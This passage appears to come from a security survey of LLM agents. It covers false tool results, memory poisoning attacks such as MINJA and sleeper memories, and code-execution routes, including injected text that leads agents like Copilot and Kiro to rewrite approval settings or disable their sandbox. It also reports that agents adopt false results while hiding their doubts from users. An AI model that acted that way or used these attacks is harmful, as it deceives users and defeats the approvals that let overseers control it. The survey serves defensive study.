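Tao and Yin set up 24 tasks on three public tables and controlled what the agent saw on its second attempt to isolate the effect of the evidence. With true data, plain retries succeeded in 48 of 48 runs and reviews of the first answer in 47 of 48. When every relevant value in the second result was also false, neither method succeeded in any of its 48 runs. Success depended on the data available to the check, and the prompt made almost no difference.

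They also ran 1,572 trials in which the proxy could alter results repeatedly, including the results of checks. In 101 of these, the agent gathered fresh evidence and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had returned false data. In the other 23, at least one check had returned unaltered data, but the scorer could find the true answer in only one of them. The agent therefore probably had no correction to ignore in most of the 101 trials.

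Checking twice is therefore weak protection when both checks depend on the same source. None of ToxicBench's tasks gave the agent a second, independent source. The invoice agent has the same problem if it can only query the supplier register again. A second query could catch a result that was changed once in transit, but it would return the same false account number if a thief had edited the register entry.

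*Sell Me This Stock* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), which Tao and Yin cite, gave manipulated tool data to agents that recommend investments. The recommendations did not necessarily improve when an agent was asked to verify its own work or when it detected the contamination. A test should therefore measure whether an agent detects a problem and, separately, whether it acts correctly on it.

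POTEMKIN and ToxicBench both use artificial settings. POTEMKIN's navigation results come entirely from citation graphs, where a failure means a wasted search or a bad reference. ToxicBench's tables have a median of 5.5 rows in the numerical tasks and 3.5 in the others, so an agent can inspect an entire table at once. A company's register might have thousands of entries and no obvious place to look for a contradiction. The researchers also chose alterations that would change the answer, so the percentages measure how agents respond to harmful false results, not how often such results occur in practice.

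### Agents that doubt a result and use it anyway

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second AI agent that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. Besides adoption, they measured what they call the override rate, which is how often a false result replaced an answer that the model could get right without the tool.

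| Tool | Adoption of a plausible false result | Override of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries from a second agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of the adoption in web search is reasonable, because people use search to find recent facts and the researchers rewrote the relevant results so that further searches tended to support the same false answer. The 12.6% adoption rate for false values unrelated to the question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, is harder to justify. The arithmetic results are also hard to justify, since the models solved 85.3% of the problems without a tool.

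In arithmetic, six models adopted 40.2% of false outputs that came through a tool call but only 1.8% of the same outputs when the user supplied them. The conditions also differed in whether the model had access to a tool, so trust in tools may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester cannot assume that an agent will treat false data pasted into a prompt the same way it would treat a real tool result.

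Models sometimes noticed the problem before giving the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues read the full reasoning of two Qwen models in the runs where the models gave a tool's false arithmetic result as their answer. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64%.

The final answer rarely mentioned the doubt. Across the search and arithmetic runs in which a model adopted a false result, only 4.2% of answers warned the user, or 1.5% excluding the one model that warned often. In *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between a model's knowledge and its tools, two people labelled 120 responses from five models to incorrect tool results and found none that acknowledged the disagreement. A manager who sees only the invoice agent's final message could therefore miss a doubt that appeared in its working.

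Some tests found weaker deference. In *ToolGate* (2026), wrong tool results overturned an image-reading agent's correct view in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). That figure is rough, because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on 35% of the cases. Models can also wrongly reject a tool's output. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that on mathematical problems, the model preferred its own reasoning to the tool's output in over half of conflicts. Rejecting correct results is as unhelpful as accepting false ones, so a fair test has to measure both errors.

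### Whether stronger models trust tools more

The evidence on how model strength affects reliance on false tool results is mixed. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a tool that predicted the subject of a research paper from its citation links. Nobody had tampered with the tool, but it made many mistakes. Among models able to use it, agreement with its predictions rose from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for one with 7 billion. The larger model could also request a score designed to flag likely errors, but in 83% of queries it made only one tool call and never received the score.

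Deferring to the prediction tool reduced accuracy. On papers whose citations mostly linked to others on the same subject, the tool was right 71% of the time, while the same 7-billion-parameter model reached 81% with a simpler tool that listed the subjects of neighbouring papers. But these models are all small and from one family, and they were instructed to consult tools before answering. The trend may largely reflect the skill needed to use a tool at all.

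Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. They also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using a subset of the questions. All four adopted roughly half of the plausible false results, including on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without search. These rates may not apply to the stronger models released since.

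Attacks that use instructions show more clearly that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran 2,000 attack cases with real tools against ten models. The 12 attack types included misleading tool names, instructions in tool descriptions, false error messages and results that impersonated the user. The average success rate was 40.35%, with a range from 19.74% against the small Llama 3.1 8B to 60.94% against DeepSeek-V3.1. The attacker's goals required tool calls, so a model that was poor at using tools often failed to carry out the attack as well as its proper task.

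GPT-5 was a partial exception to this pattern. Results that impersonated the user succeeded against it in 0.33% of cases, and false error messages in 1.31%. But when a malicious tool requested information it did not need, GPT-5 supplied the information in 98.75% of cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues compare models on both usefulness and security by multiplying the share of user tasks completed under attack by the share of attacks that fail. GPT-5 completed 84.3% of tasks and resisted 62.8% of attacks, so it scored 0.843 × 0.628 ≈ 0.53, the highest of the ten models.

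These findings are compatible because a stronger model uses its tools more, so it receives more false results and can carry out more of an attacker's instructions, but it also knows more facts that might contradict a false result. That knowledge helps less with recent information. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false results more often for fast-changing facts and for papers published after the models' training. Knowledge gives almost no protection against a false supplier account number, because the model has no reason to know the true one.

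### The model's own scepticism as a defence

Developers can easily instruct a model not to assume that its tool results are correct. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested several ways to do this on 31 mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved every graded problem when the tools returned correct results. When the researchers altered one tool result per run, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% and Sonnet's to 81.5%.

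Both models' accuracy returned to 100% when the harness did not accept their first answer and required a review. An optional verifier helped much less, with accuracy between 79% and 85%, because the models seldom used it. They called one version in 7 of 54 runs and another in 19 of 55. With the required review, each model questioned a correct tool result in only 1 of 31 clean runs.

The perfect recovery probably overstates how well the method works. The models could solve the problems without tools, and the proxy altered at most one result, so an agent could get the true value by repeating the call, as happened in 11 of the 55 reviewed runs. The lesson more likely to hold elsewhere is that developers should make important checks compulsory, since a model may not choose to run them.

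General instructions had smaller effects in the broader tests by Yang and colleagues. Asking six models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced average adoption of false results from 75.4% to 70.0% in search and from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic, without reducing accuracy when the tools returned correct results. Asking the models to compare results with their own knowledge worked better in search, reducing adoption to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Labelling a search result as low-reliability reduced adoption to 70.3%, but the tool provider must know that the result is unreliable.

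Stronger suspicion can make an agent much less useful. When Zhan and colleagues prompted agents to scrutinise tool outputs, the success rate of false content fell from 41% to 14%, and that of false trails fell from 48.5% to zero. But the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 83% to 54%. An invoice agent with the same loss would leave many valid invoices to staff, and staff who routinely override its warnings might also override a correct one.

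Yang and colleagues trained three open models to prefer answers that resisted false search results. The best reduction in adoption of false results was 4.7 points, and it came with a 1.7-point loss in accuracy on true results. In a separate experiment, they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity after a call to an arithmetic tool, and it distinguished true from false outputs almost perfectly. The models' internal states differed between true and false results even when their answers followed the false ones. Artificially strengthening that difference reduced adoption, but strong settings also made the models less accurate when tools returned true results.

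Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that sceptical prompts brought modest gains and that rejecting bad evidence helped only when the agent had a reliable answer to fall back on. A model can often recalculate a sum or recall a well-known fact, but the invoice agent cannot work out a supplier's true account number. If it doubts the number it receives, the best it can do is hold the payment and request confirmation from a person.

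## Testing whether false memories are stored and acted on

A false tool result can mislead an agent for the rest of a turn. If the agent saves the false information, it can mislead the agent again weeks later, after the email or web page it came from is gone. Memory poisoning is an attack that stores false or hostile content in an agent's memory so that it affects later work.

Testing whether an agent stores a false memory and acts on it takes at least two sessions. In the first, the agent encounters the planted content during an ordinary task. The tester then removes the content, starts a new session with the agent's memory intact, and gives it a legitimate task. Attack success rates in such tests range from zero to over 70%, depending mainly on how the system saves and retrieves memories and whether the agent also has true information that contradicts the false memory.

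### Four stages and why their rates multiply

Suppose an attacker emails the company to say that a supplier has changed banks. For the attack to work, the invoice agent must read the email, store the new account number, retrieve it when the supplier's next invoice arrives, and pay into that account. The attack fails if the saved note leaves out the number, if the memory search doesn't return the note, or if the agent uses the account number in the supplier register instead.

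Each stage receives only the cases that passed the one before. For content that the agent has read, the overall rate is therefore

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

where the bar means "given that". Suppose agents store the false note in 90% of cases, retrieve 50% of the stored notes and act on 40% of the retrieved ones. Out of 100 attempts, they store 90 notes, retrieve 45 and act on 18, so the overall rate is 18%. Someone who read only the storage rate would think the attack five times as effective as it is.

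The 18% covers a single later task, but a stored note can affect every later invoice from that supplier. At the same rates, once the note is in memory, each invoice has a 50% × 40% = 20% chance of being paid to the wrong account. Over twelve monthly invoices, the chance of at least one wrong payment would be 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93% if the invoices were independent. The true figure would probably be lower, because similar invoices tend to bring up the same notes, so an attack that fails on one invoice will often fail on the next.

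Rates from different experiments cannot safely be multiplied, because the stages affect one another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, ran four published attacks against four memory systems. The storage rate fell from 59.4% to 47.3% when the planted content was reworded so that later searches would find it. Storage also made retrieval less reliable, because memory systems often summarise or rewrite what they save. Searches found the original text 93.1% of the time when the researchers put it straight into memory, but 77.9% after the system had processed it.

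### Poisoning by an ordinary user

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early and often-cited result with an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users, whereas previous attacks had assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. The agent saves each request with the reasoning that answered it, and retrieves similar past cases as examples for new requests. In the medical version, the attacker's requests lead the agent to reason that one patient's data are now stored under another patient's number, and the agent saves that reasoning. Someone who later asks an innocent question about the first patient may get the second patient's prescription.

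The attack got its records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the intended reasoning in 76.8%, across a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as over 95% injection success and over 70% attack success, but note that the conditions were idealised, with little legitimate content in memory to compete with the false records. The attack also requires a shared memory or a hijacked account.

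### Poisoning through documents and email

An attacker who cannot use the agent may still be able to get it to read a document. In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a false memory about the user lies unused until a relevant request arrives. They created 700 cases by pairing news articles, legal filings, code and other documents with false memories to plant. In 500 cases, the false memory concerned preferences, beliefs or the assistant's manner. In the other 200, it was meant to change a later action, such as where the agent uploads files. One language model drafted the planted text and another criticised the failures until the text worked reliably.

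The researchers then tried 400 of the false memories in new sessions, half with requests related to the memory and half with unrelated ones. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among six models.

| Measure | Preferences and behaviour | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, when the model saves memories itself | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| Stored, when a separate memory manager saves them | 13.6–86.4% | 5.5–82.5% |
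| Retrieved for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Acted on once retrieved, related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Acted on once retrieved, unrelated request | 0–6% | 6–17% |
| All stages together, related request | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |
| All stages together, unrelated request | 0–1% | 0–5% |

Once a false memory was stored, whether the models used it depended mostly on its relevance. They tended to use it when it looked like helpful background, such as a preference or a workflow step, and they could follow it while appearing to do what the user had asked.

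Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest storage rate in every setting, partly because it more often refused outright. But when a false memory was already in its context, the model acted on it in 60% of related agent tasks. Storage also depended on the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything under a setup modelled on OpenAI's products and less under setups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's.

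The table also shows that multiplying separate rates can overstate the end-to-end rate. For agent actions, GPT-5.4's rates were 97%, 98% and 83%, which multiply to 79%, but the highest end-to-end rate was 66%. Pulipaka and colleagues measured storage and later use on different samples, which may explain the gap.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested a setting closer to the invoice agent. Their July 2026 tests used an office assistant that saves what it learns from emails and calendar invitations, and an attacker who can only send messages. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. They ran 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, and each run began with memories from a simulated working week. On average, the agents stored the false content about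 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

The false claim was almost always stored because most of the designs save whatever they receive without a security check. Only Mem0 and ExpeL sometimes lost it, because they rewrite content before saving it. ExpeL also had the lowest rates of acting on a false memory, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. It stores past sequences of actions as examples to learn from, so a false claim affects its behavior less than it would if recorded as a fact. But ExpeL followed ordinary injected instructions in 92% of tests, while most of the other designs almost never did.

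An agent that acts on a false memory can appear to be working normally. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 288 two-session cases, including one in which an imported note names the wrong company to receive expense payments. The researchers remove the note, but in a later session the agent still writes a complete expense summary with the wrong recipient. Across four combinations of agent and model, agents followed stored rules from outside content in 59.38% to 76.39% of cases. In 55.71% of cases, the agent followed the rule, finished the task and showed no odd behaviour such as looping. These rates cover only cases in which the agent had stored the rule. Storage was also made easier because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention.

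*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested two agent systems and four models. It found that a model could refuse a malicious instruction but still leave it in memory, where it might be followed in a later session or by a weaker model.

### How agents decide what to save

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study from June 2026, distinguish four channels through which content enters long-term memory:

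- The agent reads an instruction to save something and obeys it.
- Its standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and it judges that some content qualifies.
- A conversation ends or grows too long, and the agent saves a summary.
- The agent completes a task and saves the steps as a procedure for next time.

A false account number can enter through the second channel without any instruction attached, simply because it looks worth keeping.

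The researchers built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "later influence" is the share of stored items that changed the agent's response to a related request, so it covers retrieval and action together.

| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later influence | HERMES: stored | HERMES: later influence |
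|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to save something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Request that takes effect when the user gives a routine approval | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary will include it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact with no instruction | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
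| Harmful step in a saved procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The overall success rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, calculated by multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results. For a plain false fact, the figures are 0.5% and 27%. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from their design. HERMES has broader instructions about what to save, and it summarizes its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its saved memory into the context at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it calls a search tool.

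Rates might differ for other models. For email, chat and web content, Dash and colleagues also put the text in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted, which a real deployment may not do.

### False memories that compete with true ones

In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues repeated the MINJA attack on a health-records agent to test how well it worked when the memory already held correct records. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% against Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers added six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The agent retrieved the three records worded most like the new question. Correct records about the patient could displace false ones, and when a false record was still retrieved, the correct ones gave the model a better example to follow.

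Retrieving more records weakened this protection. With ten instead of three, the attack succeeded in 38% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% against Llama.

The test used only one pair of patients, one target question and two models that are now old. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the attack, but 50 trials can't produce a rate of 6.67%, so some of the rates may come from fewer trials.

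A student project at Stanford University in 2026 found a similar pattern with a finance assistant. False memories about details such as the user's rent or pay reached the assistant's context in 96.5% of 600 tests, but the assistant gave the false value in only 8.83%. The memory store also held true memories, and in about half the tests the assistant saw some entries from a read-only ledger. It gave the false value in 6.8% of tests with ledger entries and 10.7% without them. Because the rate was low even without the ledger, the true memories were probably the main reason the assistant rarely gave the false value. In a separate trial with 18 questions in each condition, five answers contained the false value when the assistant could choose whether to use the ledger tool, and only one did when it had to use the tool.

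Sunil and colleagues expect that the millions of records in a real hospital system would make such attacks very difficult. Tests by Zang and colleagues in September 2026 give little support for that. They filled each memory with 1,000 legitimate items, including the correct answers to the test questions, and adapted the earlier attacks to arrive through outside content. MINJA still succeeded from start to finish in 48.2% of cases, the sleeper attack in 35.7% and the email attack in 32.0%. Their own attack, tuned for all the stages together, reached 73.4%. When they increased the store from 100 to 3,000 items, it still succeeded in 59% to 69% of cases.

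A large memory store offers limited protection by size alone, because most of its records are irrelevant to any one request. An attacker who can guess the subject of a future request can write a note that closely matches it, and the note then competes only with the few true memories on that subject. For example, two correct records about the right patient may protect better than thousands about other patients.

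Unrelated memories can still crowd out a less closely matched note. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) followed a single malicious instruction through 155 sequences of tasks, of up to 60 sessions each, using five memory systems. When all the tasks were of one kind, four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, but a retrieved instruction changed the agent's behaviour only about a quarter of the time. With A-MEM, for example, the agent retrieved the instruction in 89.84% of later tasks and followed it in 23.39% of those, or 21% of all later tasks.

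The researchers next loaded the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, then mixed different kinds of task. Under these conditions the instruction affected between 0% and 5.32% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. But with Memora, the most exposed system, it affected at least one later task in 45.16% of sequences. Sequences averaged about 21 later tasks, so even a low rate per task could affect many sequences.

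The high and low success rates in these studies are therefore compatible, because an invented preference often has nothing to contradict it, while a false rent figure conflicts with the true one. Nothing in the invoice agent's memory would contradict a false note about a new supplier. A false note about a supplier that the agent pays every month would conflict with correct notes, but the agent would have a reason to prefer the false note if it said that the supplier's details had changed. Checking the register would then help only if the agent gave the register priority over the note.

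### Trust scores in the health-record study

Sunil and colleagues also tried to keep false records out of memory by giving each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1. The score combined a model's assessment of the record with checks for dangerous code, suspicious wording and agreement with the known correct answer. The system stored only records with a high enough score, lowered the scores as records aged, and ignored any whose score fell below a threshold.

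The filter failed in opposite ways in its two runs. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, none of which scored above 0.4. This kept out anything false but left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each a perfect score of 1.0, although 54 of them contained the attack. The check at retrieval relied on the same scores, so it would have let all 54 through.

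The researchers conclude that the score measured the model's confidence, not the safety of the record. A well-worded false explanation can raise that confidence. Most real uses would also lack known answers for comparison, since a company that already had the right answer would not need to ask the agent. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any claim that one record has replaced another against a database that users cannot change. For the invoice agent, that would mean comparing a new account number with a verified supplier record, which is more reliable than a model's opinion of an email.

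### Why useful memory is also exposed

Memory helps most when an agent saves details without being told to and recalls them without a reminder, but the agent can save and recall false details in the same way. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write to and retrieve from memory more freely are "proportionally easier to poison", but they compared only two agents and did not measure how useful each agent's memory was.

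Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured both how well agents recalled past conversations and how often a malicious instruction affected their later tasks. They loaded the memory with ordinary conversations, then asked questions about them at the end of each sequence. Agents using A-MEM and Memora answered 76.86% and 75.00% correctly, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three systems, but they also had the largest shares of later tasks affected by the instruction. Task completion did not follow the same pattern. Agents using Graphiti, one of the other three systems, completed the most tasks (82.65%), and the instruction affected only 1.54% of their later tasks. The ranking is tentative because the questions came from just 31 conversation histories, but it suggests that a company can give up some recall without necessarily losing performance on its tasks.

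Developers can adjust how many memories an agent retrieves. When the agent retrieved only the best match, Zang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 34% to 39% of cases. With five memories, it succeeded in 67% to 73%, and retrieving more made little further difference. An agent that retrieves only one memory is less exposed, but it may also miss an older memory that contradicts the false one.

Agents can be more selective about what they save with little loss in answer quality, at least in a simulated office. Torres and colleagues had a language model score each candidate memory on a checklist that included its source, whether it contradicted other memories, and whether it could redirect the agent's actions. The strictest version cut storage of false content to an average of 15% with three of the four models, though Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77%. Adding a second check at retrieval brought overall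 attack success below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. In the detailed results for A-MEM, answer quality usually fell by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, so attackers who did might succeed more often.

A strict policy could do more harm in the case of the invoice agent. A genuine notice of new bank details comes from outside the company, contradicts an existing note and redirects money, so the policy is likely to reject it. If the agent simply discards the notice, it will keep paying into an account that the supplier may have closed. As with a doubtful tool result, it is safer to hold the payment until a person has confirmed the change.

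## Finding the ways an attacker can run code

False tool results and false memories do harm by misleading the model. An attacker who can run programs on the machines behind the agent doesn't need to mislead it. Someone checking an agent for this danger should look for four routes:

- Software flaw: the harness or a tool server mishandles outside data, which lets an attacker run commands.
- Malicious package: somebody installs a tool whose code does more than its description admits.
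- Injected instruction: hostile text leads the agent to run a command in a shell it can already use.
- Changed settings: hostile text leads the agent to edit a settings file, and the edit removes an approval step or registers a new program to run.

Making a model more sceptical may help it resist injected instructions and hostile requests to change settings. It does not stop an attacker from exploiting a software flaw without going through the model, and it does little against a malicious package whose code runs during an ordinary tool call.

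### Flaws in the harness and tool servers

The program mcp-remote connects an agent application to a tool server elsewhere on the network. If the server requires a login, it sends the address of a login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in the user's browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) reports that a malicious server could send a crafted address that ran commands on the user's machine. The researchers fully controlled the commands on Windows but had more limited control on macOS and Linux. An attacker on the same local network could also exploit the flaw by hijacking an unencrypted connection to a legitimate server. The attack happened while mcp-remote was connecting, before the model had read anything from the server.

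Developers use MCP Inspector to test MCP servers. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), early versions did not authenticate requests to the component that launches those servers, so an outsider whose request reached that component could run commands. Tenable, whose researchers found the flaw, reported over 38,000 downloads of the tool a week. A company might leave MCP Inspector out of its finished agent but still have it on a developer's computer that also holds the agent's credentials. An inventory of the agent's software should therefore cover development tools.

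Popular agents can accumulate such flaws quickly. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, count more than 100 CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, including five critical and 41 high-severity ones. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports eight flaws involving the configuration of Git, the standard system for tracking code changes. These flaws could let a code repository received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no fix when the article appeared in September 2026.

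Users may not hear about a fix when it arrives. In October 2026, Poireault reported in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that, according to the security company Pillar Security, the coding agent OpenCode had fixed a critical flaw without telling users. A company that updates only after reading a security notice would have stayed exposed.

### Malicious tool packages

A tool usually runs with the agent's access to the computer's files. According to *MalTool*, released in February 2026, these files often include the agent's memory, its reference documents, and its passwords and keys. The tool normally can't see the user's request unless the agent passes it on, but it doesn't need the request to steal or change files.

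The researchers used language models to write tools with 13 harmful behaviours, including stealing credentials, deleting or encrypting files, and downloading further programs. An automatic checker ran each tool to confirm that it worked, and rejected tools too similar to earlier ones. This produced 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour. The researchers then inserted the harmful code into 5,727 real tools. They tested 130 of these by hand, and every one carried out the harmful behaviour while still doing its advertised job. With commercial models, a working malicious tool cost 1.3 to 3.3 cents on average, and the models' safety training did not prevent the attack.

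Six existing scanners did poorly at separating these tools from harmless ones. The table gives averages calculated from the results for each behaviour and each category of harmless tool.

| Scanner | Missed malicious tools written from scratch | Missed real tools with harmful code added | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | Over 99% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
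| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

The combined scanner was 81% accurate overall, but a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 86% because most of the test cases were malicious. Cisco's scanner raised few false alarms and caught most tools that sent files to an attacker. However, it missed every tool that inserted false records into memory, so a clean scan is poor evidence that a tool won't tamper with the agent's memory.

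Malicious packages also circulate outside the lab. Pirch and colleagues cite VirusTotal's February 2026 report of hundreds of malicious skills, add-ons that give an agent new instructions and sometimes new code. Public listings often fail to keep them out. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at OX Security, a software security company, got a test payload into nine of 11 MCP registries.

Reviewing a package helps only if the agent runs the version that was reviewed. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that marketplaces tied each plugin to a reviewed version by its hash, a short fingerprint of the code. The agents requested the version with that hash but never verified that the code they received matched it. An attacker could therefore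 run unreviewed code on a developer's machine. The remedy is to check the downloaded code against the hash before running it.

### Injected instructions that reach a shell

Some agents are authorised to use a command shell, so an attacker who can control the agent's next command does not need a conventional software flaw to run code. One example is Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with over a million downloads. *Amazon Q Developer*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes how hostile text could make the assistant run arbitrary commands on a developer's computer without their consent.

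Harnesses often ask for approval before running risky commands, but this protects the user only if the harness correctly identifies the risky ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a failure in Claude Code. The agent needed approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not for ping, which is ordinarily a harmless way to check whether another computer responds. The harness did not adequately limit what the agent could send with ping, so instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and use ping to send them to an attacker.

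An agent without a shell tool may still be able to run shell commands through another tool. BeyondMachines reports flaws in three connectors that link the Claude Desktop application to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. The connectors built system commands from text without sanitizing it, so ordinary interactions with the AI could lead to code execution. They ran outside any sandbox, with full access to the user's system. KOI Security rated the flaws 8.9 out of 10 for severity. An analyst should therefore check which programs each tool starts and where their arguments come from.

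### Settings that the agent can rewrite

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, could create and edit files in a project without approval, including a file that could hold an experimental setting to turn off all confirmation requests. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* shows how hidden text could lead Copilot to change this setting and then run commands without confirmation. The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) records the fix.

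The coding agent Amp had a similar weakness. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, the agent could edit its list of commands that needed no approval and its list of tool servers. Amp started newly added servers immediately, so the attacker's code could run without a separate shell command.

The problem persisted after fixes to individual agents or files. stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) records another Copilot flaw, published on 20 November 2025. A researcher's social media post, collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, links this flaw to a bypass of the earlier fix. SecurityWeek reports a flaw rated 8.6 in the code editor Cursor, through which injected text could create a new list of tool servers and run code without approval.

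Kiro, a code editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had the problem twice. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes a flaw in how Kiro handled its settings, which AWS fixed by 5 August 2025. Almost a year later, *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) described another. Kiro could edit its list of tool servers without approval, and it then loaded the new list automatically. Each entry included a command to start the server, so whoever controlled the list could run programs with the user's access. In Fishbein's demonstration, the user approved only the download of a web page, and hidden text on the page led Kiro to change the list and run the attacker's command within one or two attempts. Kiro sometimes asked the user to approve the new settings but loaded them whatever the user answered.

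*DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that attacker-supplied text could lead agents to switch off the sandbox that limited their access to files. Versions 0.1.2-alpha.2 and later fix the flaw.

A project's files can also contain dangerous settings that take effect before the model has done anything. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a version of the Amazon Q extension that loaded tool servers from a project's files without asking. Opening a malicious repository could therefore run code with access to the developer's cloud credentials. Adversa AI found that a repository could approve its own tool server in Claude Code once the user had accepted a general prompt to trust the project. When Claude Code ran unattended on a build server, it skipped even that prompt.

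An analyst can find this route by listing every file and setting that determines what the agent may run, then checking whether the agent or a downloaded project can change any of them. The list should include the settings of other agents on the same machine, because Embrace The Red warns that one agent may be able to rewrite another's. An approval prompt protects these settings only if the harness blocks each change until the user approves it.

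The next table lists the dates, scores and fixes for the main flaws. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Route | Date | CVSS score | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-remote | Software flaw | Published 9 July 2025 | 9.6 | Version 0.1.16 | JFrog |
| MCP Inspector | Software flaw | Published 13 June 2025 | 9.4 | Version 0.14.1 | NVD |
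| Amazon Q Developer | Injected instruction | 2025 | None; AWS issued no CVE | Patched by AWS | Embrace The Red |
| GitHub Copilot | Changed settings | Published 12 August 2025 | 7.8 | Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 | Microsoft |
| Amp | Changed settings | Found July 2025 | None given | Within days of the report | Embrace The Red |
| Kiro | Changed settings | Published 20 July 2026 | None given | Confirmed in version 0.11.130 | Fishbein |

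Malicious packages have no row in the table because CVSS rates flaws in software, and a package designed to do harm should be removed. Other flaws without scores were not necessarily minor. AWS had decided not to issue a CVE for the 2026 Kiro flaw when Fishbein's report appeared, but Hyrax's *AI Coding Agent RCEs Are Now a Pattern* (2026) later listed it as CVE-2026-10591. A company that searches for dangerous flaws only by CVE number could miss several of these cases.

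### What running code gives an attacker

An attacker's program has the same access as the account it runs under. Fishbein's demonstration program sent out only the computer's name, the username and the type of system, but it could have run any command the developer could. On the invoice agent's host, a program could copy the bank credentials, and the attacker could then use them from another machine, even after the company had shut the agent down.

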